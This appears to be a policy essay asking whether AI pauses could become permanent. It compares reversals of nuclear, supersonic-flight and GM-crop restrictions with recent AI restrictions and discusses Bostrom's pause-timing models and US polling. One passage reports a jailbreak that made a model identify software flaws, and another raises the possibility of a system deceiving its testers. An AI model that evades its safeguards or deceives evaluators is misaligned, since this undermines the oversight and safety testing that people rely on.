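The debate has since revived. In March 2026 the far-right party AfD proposed returning to nuclear power. In June a group of former plant managers wrote to the government that reactivation was "a technically feasible and sensible option", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The last three reactors produced about 32 terawatt-hours a year, enough for some nine million households. One study estimated that a restart would take four years, though *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the site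 news.de, argued that it would cost more than it was worth. The reactors' owners have shown little interest and are dismantling them. Each year of dismantling makes a restart more expensive, so the policy is getting harder to reverse even as more people regret it.

### Japan and Belgium

Japan went back to nuclear power while Germany was still leaving it. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 politicians would not agree to let them restart. By May 2012 all 54 were off, though no law had closed them. Two then restarted and ran for about a year. In September 2012 the government set a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost an election three months later and its successor dropped the goal.

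Japan's new nuclear regulator issued stricter safety rules in July 2013, and operators began applying to restart reactors under them. Sendai 1 restarted first, in August 2015, four years and five months after the Fukushima accident. The main pressure to restart came from the cost of imported gas and coal, which helped push Japan into its first annual trade deficit in three decades. By early 2026 about 15 reactors had restarted, including one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, and operators had permanently retired another 21. Of the cases here, Japan's comes closest to a licensing regime for AI. As with new drugs in the United States, companies could find out what would satisfy the regulator. Even so, most of the reactors Japan had before the accident were still not running fifteen years later.

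Belgium passed a law to phase out nuclear power in January 2003. It forbade new reactors and limited the seven existing ones to 40 years each, so that the last would close in 2025. Parliament postponed some closures when it worried about running short of power. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8. The other five reactors had closed by the end of that year.

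The same energy shock led Belgium to extend nuclear power by ten years and Germany by three and a half months, though Green ministers were in charge of energy in both countries. Timing probably explains part of the difference. Belgium's two reactors had more than three years left to run, which left time to negotiate with the owner and prepare the plants. Germany's reactors had nine months left, and their owners had stopped planning beyond 2022.

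Phase-outs also influence one another. In Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), Alexander Kaufman recalls asking a representative of Spain's clean-energy companies in 2024 what might make the country drop its plan to close its reactors. She pointed to Germany and said, "We are following them." Conservative parties that favor nuclear power decisively won Spain's election on 29 November 2026, although it was mostly about other issues. If the new government keeps the plants open, Spain will have reversed its phase-out before it took effect, which is much cheaper than reversing it afterwards.

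### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for about six months, with up to eight booms a day, to see whether residents would get used to them. Roughly a quarter said they could never get used to the booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission.

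To prevent sonic booms, the FAA banned supersonic flight over land rather than limiting the booms themselves, because nobody could reliably monitor or control them at the time and researchers had not found a level that the public would accept. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency acknowledged even then that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. A limit on the compute used to train AI has the same weakness, because it could keep blocking models after somebody has learned to make them safe.

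One way to avoid the boom is called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 295 metres per second in the cold air where airliners cruise and about 340 in the warmer air near the ground. A plane flying at 325 metres per second is supersonic at its own altitude but slower than sound travels near the ground. Its shock waves bend as they descend into warmer air and turn back upwards before reaching the ground. NASA measured the effect in test flights in 2012, and the company Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in February 2025.

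The law changed slowly. The FAA asked for information on future supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed noise limits for them in 1990 and withdrew the proposal in 1994, saying it needed more research. It proposed new limits in 2020, then worked on an international standard instead. These efforts mainly concerned noise around airports, and the ban on overland supersonic flight stayed in place throughout.

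In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December. The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill in March that would give the FAA a year to remove the ban, and a Senate committee approved a similar one in July. The comment period on the proposal closed in August, more than 53 years after the ban began, and the FAA has not yet issued a final rule.

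The proposed rule is also narrow. It would let a plane exceed the speed of sound if the pressure from its boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot on the ground. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that flew passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, produced about 2 pounds per square foot. The limit allows Mach cutoff, but that works only a little above the speed of sound, and Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound. NASA's experimental X-59, which is shaped to soften the boom to a thump, would not qualify if the thump exceeded the limit. The FAA does not expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of an airliner under this rule alone, because the agency has yet to set limits for take-off and landing noise.

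The ban's harm is hard to estimate. No airliner has flown supersonically since Concorde retired, but Congress had stopped funding an American rival in 1971, before the ban, and Concorde burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it even for ocean routes. The FAA could quantify only $2.4 million in paperwork savings. It could not count flights on aircraft that nobody had built. Peltzman had the same difficulty with drugs that companies had never developed.

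### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops after 1998 without passing a ban. In June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe this as a political decision to wait for a more rigorous system.

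The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about an EU moratorium on approving biotech products. The EU's lawyers denied that any moratorium existed, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. In 2006 the WTO panel found that it had existed and had caused undue delay to 24 of the 27 applications in the case. A government with a de facto ban may never have to defend it, because it can say that each application is still under review.

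The halt ended before the ruling. On 19 May 2004 the European Commission approved a pest-resistant sweet corn called Bt11 for food. The member states had failed to agree on whether it was safe, so the decision fell to the Commission (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*). The new labelling and tracing rules had taken effect a month earlier, which suggests that the halt ended because the five countries had got the rules they asked for. American pressure probably helped too. The halt had lasted just under five years from the June declaration, and about six from the last approval.

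Few products followed. Syngenta, which made the sweet corn, chose not to sell it in Europe, according to Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all*. Bayer had just given up on growing GM maize in Britain, and biotech companies were cutting their European investment because most consumers did not want the food, according to CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop*. American industry groups estimated their lost exports at about $300 million a year. Lieberman and Zito's *Contested Frames* found that GM foods were still hard to buy in EU shops years after the WTO ruling.

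GM farming recovered even less. The EU approved one new GM crop for planting, a potato for industrial starch, in 2010, and its maker withdrew it two years later. An insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, before the halt, is the only GM crop that EU farmers grow, mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let countries ban planting on their own territory, and more than half of them did. Worldwide, farmers plant about 200 million hectares of GM crops. Some of the gap reflects what Europeans want to eat, so not all of it is a loss.

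Gene editing, a newer technology, can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 GM law also covered plants edited this way. The European Commission proposed separate rules for them in July 2023, and the Parliament and member states adopted them on 17 June 2026. The new rules will apply from July 2028, ten years after the ruling.

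Once the rules apply, plants with a limited number of changes that could have come about through ordinary breeding will count as conventional. Plants with more extensive changes, and any that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide, will not, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) adds that there is still no route to approval for edited farm animals or microbes. Competition was a large part of the case for the change, since companies elsewhere were already selling edited crops or close to doing so. The EU loosened its rules by exempting a newer, milder technique, while the old one is still as restricted as before.

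### How to count the cases

| Restriction | Began | Reversed | Time taken | Main causes of reversal | State of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear phase-out | March 2011 | Not reversed | 15 years 9 months so far | None yet | All 17 reactors closed |
| Japanese reactor shutdown | March 2011 | August 2015 (first lasting restart) | 4 years 5 months | Cost of imported fuel, change of government | About 15 of 54 reactors restarted |
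| Belgian nuclear phase-out | January 2003 | May 2025 | 22 years 4 months | Energy shock of 2022 | Two of seven reactors running |
| US ban on overland supersonic flight | April 1973 | Repeal proposed July 2026 | Over 53 years | New technology, foreign competition | No supersonic airliner since 2003 |
| EU halt on GM approvals | June 1999 | May 2004 | 4 years 11 months | New labelling rules, trade complaint | One GM crop grown |
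| EU rules on gene-edited plants | July 2018 | June 2026 (applies July 2028) | 7 years 11 months to the new law | New technology, foreign competition | Edited crops developed abroad first |

We can make a rough forecast from this table if we assume that the chance of reversal is the same every year. The best estimate of that chance is then the number of reversals divided by the total number of years the restrictions were in force. Counting the German and American bans as not yet reversed, there were four reversals in about 108 years, or 3.7% a year. At that rate, a ban has about a 15% chance of lasting fifty years.

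But the answer depends heavily on which cases are included. Austrians voted in 1978 not to switch on their only nuclear plant, and Austria still bans nuclear power. Adding this case raises the estimated chance of a ban lasting fifty years to about 27%. Adding the seven-month moratorium on recombinant DNA instead lowers it to about 10%. The cases are not a random sample. People remember bans that lasted long enough to cause an argument, and forget those that a legislature quietly dropped after a year or that have lasted a century because nobody misses the product.

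Barnett's list in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* also includes only the examples that came to mind, so its even split between three moratoriums that ended quickly and three kinds that became lasting bans doesn't show the odds of either outcome. One example could go in either group. Barnett counts the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests as permanent because a treaty banned such tests in 1963. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, so the original moratorium lasted less than three years.

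A fair count would require tracking every technology restriction that a given set of governments adopted in, say, the 1970s, until it ended or until today. It would also require a definition of "ended". Europe's halt on GM crops lasted five years if it ended with the first new approval, but it is still in place after 28 years if ending means that farmers can plant new GM varieties across most of the continent. Even a perfect count would mostly cover technologies that mattered less, and to fewer governments, than advanced AI might.

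These cases are evidence that governments sometimes lift such restrictions, but that is little comfort to people who want the technology in their own lifetimes. Someone who was 40 when the United States banned supersonic flight over land would now be 93. An AI freeze that lasted as long would end too late for most of the adults who had hoped AI would cure their diseases.

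## Have restrictions on AI been lifted once imposed?

Governments have lifted or loosened most of the restrictions they have placed on AI, usually within weeks or months. Restrictions on reactors and supersonic aircraft took years or decades to reverse, but they also stopped much more. The AI restrictions took particular products off the market or made companies report on their work, while frontier development continued. The main AI restriction that has not ended quickly is an American system of government review before release, which began in the summer of 2026 and has no end date.

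| Restriction | Legal instrument | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian block on ChatGPT | Emergency order under EU data protection law | 31 March – 28 April 2023 | 4 weeks |
| President Biden's reporting rules | Executive order | 30 October 2023 – 20 January 2025 | Just under 15 months |
| US block on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control directive | 12–30 June 2026 | 18 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None (government request) | 26 June – 8 July 2026 | 12 days |
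| US review before release | Executive order and unpublished framework | Since August 2026 | No end date |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | EU regulation | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Not yet in force |
| Anthropic's training delay | None (company decision) | November 2026 – January 2027 | At least 6 weeks |

### Blocks on ChatGPT and Claude

At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training ChatGPT on people's data, that the chatbot gave false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

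Within two weeks the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, give them a way to deal with false statements about themselves, and ask users their age. OpenAI made enough of these changes to reopen the service on 28 April. The Garante let ChatGPT return long before December 2024, when it finished investigating whether the company had broken the law.

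A restriction can end this quickly only if the company wants to meet the conditions. The companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek told the Garante that European law did not apply to them. The Garante blocked the chatbot in January 2025, and no settlement followed within four weeks.

The American government acted more abruptly in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

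The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 identify some software flaws. Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify a recall. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

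The government eventually lifted the controls, accepting much less than full resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June officials let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July.

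Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small. The company says that much weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that government testers agreed its safeguards were very strong. If so, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers.

Lifting the block did not return Anthropic to its position on 9 June. The new filter also stops more harmless requests from programmers, and the company promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for government tests. Some of this cooperation predated the dispute, but the new commitments fit Higgs's ratchet on a small scale, because some of the oversight remained after the emergency measure ended.

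### Rules withdrawn or postponed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their plans and share the results of safety tests. It did not require anyone to get permission. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this without a vote in Congress because Biden had imposed the rules by executive order.

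Less than seventeen months later, Trump signed his own AI order, and some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government had shifted its focus from whether AI systems have the right values to whether attackers could misuse them. As with pathogen research, the government removed one restriction and then introduced another after a scare, in this case over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

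The European Union postponed some of its AI rules before they took effect. Its AI Act of 2024 requires companies to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight if their systems help decide things such as who gets a job or a loan. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and similar ones for AI inside products such as medical devices a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

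The postponement shows that lawmakers will delay a rule that seems likely to be unworkable, but not that they would repeal one already in force. It also has little to do with frontier training, because the Omnibus left in place the EU's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The same law added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people.

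### De facto licensing in the United States

The government's voluntary review of new models is based on Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. Because these partners get the model first, the public might wait longer than a month. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence.

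Ten days later the government forced Fable 5 off the market. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman told his followers this was "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Writing between those dates, Timothy B. Lee concluded from the GPT-5.6 case that Anthropic had not been a special case (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*).

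Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, used the same phrase in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October (Conner, 2026). He had argued in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step creates a licensing regime but that the steps together do, because any company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will treat a request as an order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described a preapproval regime that was voluntary only in name.

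Few people know the framework's terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the finished framework to leading companies in early August, and they agreed to it. Sources told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026). Axios reported in September that officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely on memory.

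The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

A company that the government keeps waiting also has no clear remedy. The order has no expiry date, no test that a model must pass before release, and no appeal procedure, and it creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. Officially, a developer does not need permission, so there is no refusal to challenge. Export controls are a formal legal act, but Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export control statute from the usual judicial review. Legal analysts at Just Security expected courts to block any mandatory permit system that lacked a basis in statute. But a company would have to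 sue first, and one that wants its next model cleared has good reason not to.

Critics see this as the beginning of lasting control. Opponents can seek to repeal a formal ban, but informal pressure is easy to deny, as the EU's halt on GM crops was. The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system".

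Other people value the flexibility. Officials can quickly change an unpublished framework as they learn what new models can do, and a later president can scrap it as fast as Trump scrapped Biden's order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought Trump's order laid the basis for a workable regime and regretted only that it was not mandatory. Even Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but he wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to disclosure and judicial review. Amodei has also asked for a defined process.

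The critics are right that the arrangement could last, but most of them warn of favoritism rather than a freeze. Conner imagines a president clearing one company's model while holding back a rival's, or giving one political party early access before an election. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules. A president who uses approvals as favors has to keep granting them. A freeze would be more likely under a president who wanted one, since that president could stop clearing models without announcing a ban or asking Congress for a vote.

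### Anthropic's training delay

The halt Anthropic announced on 30 November is unusual because it applies to training and has a stated length. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved to projects such as alignment and that customers kept the current models.

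Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thought it mattered less. In his group's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

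"At least six weeks" is a minimum, like the six months in the 2023 open letter, so the delay could overrun as the pathogen pauses did. But Anthropic loses ground to its competitors every week it waits, and it can end the halt without anyone's agreement. If pretraining starts in January, Anthropic will have shown that a company can keep to its own timetable, which is much easier than getting several governments to end a shared pause.

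### How strong the evidence is

ChatGPT is only four years old, so none of these restrictions could yet have caused the ten-year delay in Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause. They also didn't hold back frontier AI as a whole. Anthropic could keep developing models while Fable 5 was off the market, and it released an upgraded version on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

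The blocks also ended quickly for reasons that might not apply to a general pause. OpenAI could write a privacy notice and Anthropic could train a filter within weeks, and officials could check the results. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a much more capable model would try to escape human control. Both companies were losing business while rivals kept selling. The Trump administration wanted American AI to succeed, but a government might want AI to stop after a disaster.

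The list of cases leans towards restrictions that ended, since a block lifted after 18 days gets news coverage both when it starts and when it ends. American controls on selling advanced chips to China, by contrast, have been in place in some form since October 2022.

The record still counts a little against the fear of a permanent freeze. In June 2026 officials were keeping a model off the market and holding it to a safety standard that nobody could fully meet, which is how Barnett's third route to an indefinite pause begins. They accepted a partial fix in under three weeks. That should weaken the expectation that regulators will never accept imperfect evidence about AI, though it is only one case, and it concerned software flaws. A better test would be a restriction that stopped every leading company from training larger models for a year or more, but no government has tried one.

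## Could public hostility to AI lead to a permanent ban?

Most of the governments that have lifted AI restrictions so far wanted the industry to grow, but their voters may not. If enough people came to hate AI, politicians might find it safer to keep a ban than to end it, even after researchers had learned to make AI safe. Some of the people who take AI catastrophe most seriously have worried about this. American polls from September 2026 show widespread unease, though most people seem to want AI slowed rather than stopped.

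### Bostrom's fear of a "permafrost"

Nick Bostrom did much to start the debate about AI risk with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In November 2023 he told UnHerd that it would be "tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", because he thought a really great future required it. He had begun to worry about overshoot, a reaction that restricts AI more, or for longer, than the risk warrants. He feared that AI might become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it, which might lead to a "permafrost" in which nobody ever built advanced AI. He thought this was unlikely, but less unlikely than it had seemed a year earlier. He still wanted concern about AI to increase slightly and then stop growing.

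Bostrom's reasoning rested partly on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Suppose synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI each have a 10% chance of killing everyone. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive all three, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If AI comes first and then protects people from the other two, the total is 10%. These figures are illustrative, and Bostrom acknowledged that people need time to prepare for AI. On these numbers, developing AI first would be a mistake if haste raised its risk above 27%.

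Accelerationists took the interview as a recantation. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to it with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist", a reference to Peter Thiel's name for him. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023) called this reading highly misleading. Bostrom did say he regretted focusing on risk, but he had spent about 80% of the interview warning about AI. Most people who feared extinction also already agreed that never building advanced AI would be tragic. Mowshowitz put the chance that it would never be built at between 1% and 10%, assuming that it is not too hard to build and that civilization survives the next few decades. He was also more skeptical than Bostrom that a taboo could last indefinitely.

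Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the risk of overshooting was real but far smaller than the risk of doing too little. He expected some overreaction in any realistic future where humanity survives, since governments rarely get a policy exactly right. In 2022, he had written that the institute's leaders thought never building advanced AI would be "the worst catastrophe in history".

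In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance of ruin within a century without AI at more than 50%. He thought synthetic biology the most likely cause of ruin without AI, followed by a mix of stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates. He didn't conclude that AI should go faster. A 50% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.7% a year, so a five-year pause would add roughly 3.4 percentage points of risk, and less if the other threats take generations to mature, as he expects. The pause would be worthwhile if it cut the 20% risk from AI by more than that, but a permanent pause would carry the full 50% risk. Alexander still supported campaigning for a global pause in November 2026, according to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but he objected to a strategy built on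 getting people to stop unilaterally.

### How long should people now alive want to wait?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a delay should last, considering only the interests of people alive today. This is a large change from his older utilitarian argument, on which even a delay of millions of years could be worthwhile. Most people alive today will be dead within a few decades, so they could not benefit from such a long delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

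In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it cures aging, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years, which is what people would get if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if the chance of disaster is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

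Waiting can be better still, because safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the chance of disaster today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400). The best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or zero if that comes out negative. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The expression in square brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by 0.105 gives 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, but a fifth of the people who were alive at the start have died waiting. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is only eight months.

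The table shows the same model's estimates of the harm from choosing the wrong delay, measured in expected remaining years of life for an average person alive today.

| Launch date | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,120 | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 1,033 | 910 |
| After 50 years | 429 | 429 |
| Never | 40 | 40 |

If the risk starts at 50%, a pause can last about 28 years before it becomes worse than launching at once, so even a pause that ran nearly three times as long as planned would be better than none. If it starts at 20%, the limit is about 16 months, and the ideal pause adds less than a year of expected life. People who disagree about overshoot may therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is.

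The difference between a long freeze and a permanent one also matters much less on this view. After fifty years, about 71% of the people alive at the start would be dead and would gain nothing if a government then lifted the freeze.

### Why Bostrom prefers a late pause

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best time to pause is near the end of development, when a company has a system that could become superintelligent but has not yet released it. Safety researchers can then test and adjust that system and use it to help with their work, instead of practicing on weaker ones. Bostrom assumes that the risk would fall at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and about 5% a year after that. At those rates, the first sixteen months would cut the risk by almost half, a reduction that would take nearly thirteen years at 5% a year.

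That is why so many of his results are 1.3 years, when the fast progress ends. In one scenario, where the system is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to develop it without delay and then wait 1.3 years before launch. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he assumes the size of the gain from this final wait, and it could be much smaller if the system deceived its testers.

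He also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one they needed. An exemption for national security could push AI into the military. Enforcement could require a system of control that outlived its purpose, and a short moratorium could become a "de facto permaban".

How likely a pause is to become permanent depends, he thinks, on who imposes it:

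- A leading company that spends its own head start on safety can pause only until a competitor catches up, so the halt ends by itself. Anthropic's six-week training delay is roughly of this kind.
- A government moratorium can last longer than it should. Bostrom thinks permanence is less likely if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows "a general political anti-AI mobilization".
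- A strictly enforced worldwide ban has the highest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

In a footnote, Bostrom describes how a delay could continue without any hostility. The people in charge of a launch are usually neither very old nor very sick, so they would personally benefit from waiting. By the time they are old, younger officials with the same reason to wait have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single company or an international body controlled the timing.

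### Häggström's reply

The paper shocked some of Bostrom's admirers. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counted him among the thinkers who had most influenced his views on AI, but called the case for acceleration abhorrent. He objected that the calculations leave out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work had put first, and that they measure well-being rather than what people want. He thought most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He was also angry that the paper has "not a word about consent". He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

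Häggström also objected to Bostrom's disclaimer that he was only exploring one perspective and not recommending a policy. He compared this to a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told another critic that he would not argue this perspective was the correct one, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments, too, care much more about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

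One of Häggström's examples, that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95% risk of disaster, makes the paper's advice sound more reckless than it is. In the basic model, this happens only if safety research makes no progress. If the risk falls by even 0.1% a year, the recommended wait is almost 17 years. But the results depend heavily on the assumption of a 1,400-year life. When Bostrom assumes that superintelligence adds only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch falls from 97% to 33%.

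Ignoring future generations overstates the harm of delay, but they would lose the most from a permanent freeze if superintelligence really is necessary for a great future. Häggström's demand for consent could also produce a long halt. He conceded that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket ban, and even a majority might refuse for decades.

### What Americans told pollsters

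AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. Around eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

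Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast doesn't necessarily want to ban it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found earlier in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. Many were optimistic about what AI could do for science. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll also wanted the government to make technological innovation a high priority.

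Opposition is stronger when pollsters ask about superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported a study in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. Their position is close to that of the 2025 statement on superintelligence. A ban limited to superintelligence would not affect existing chatbots, so voters could support it without giving up anything they use. Such a ban might be easier to pass than a general one, and harder to repeal.

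Both September polls followed Dario Amodei's essay on pacing and the other AI executives' endorsements of it. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, argued that admitting the danger makes people more afraid. This is plausible, since a warning from the people selling a product is hard to dismiss. But each poll was taken only once, after the essay and endorsements, so neither can show whether opinion changed.

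The agreement between the parties could make a restriction last, because a law that both had voted for would be harder to remove than President Biden's executive order was. For now, neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would benefit, although 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI.

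Public concern about AI has so far changed policy much less than Bostrom feared. He said in 2023 that if attitudes kept changing at the same pace for the next year "and the year after and the year after that", the world would be close to a permanent ban. Those three years have passed. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to outlaw the most advanced AI, which few politicians would have proposed in 2023, but Congress has passed no ban and the European Union has postponed some of its rules.

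### Jobs, electricity and children

Many people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, so a safety breakthrough would not reassure them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

In the AP-NORC poll, protecting American workers ranked about as high as keeping AI under human control, with support from roughly eight in ten people for each. If 80% of people hold each view, at least 60% hold both. So if researchers solved the safety problem during a pause, most of the people who had wanted the pause for safety reasons might still have a reason to be wary of ending it.

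But a government could protect workers and still let companies train new models. It could require a human driver in every truck, tax automation or pay people who lose their jobs. Theusch has no obvious reason to object to an AI that designs medicines. These alternatives would be less convincing if AI could do nearly all intellectual work, because then almost everyone would be in his position.

Electricity is easier to deal with. Data centers were an issue in several major races before the November 2026 elections, as Ortutay and Sanders reported, and some local governments had already halted construction. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year after residents objected to a proposed project. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, and two months later New York legislators introduced a bill to halt permits for at least three years.

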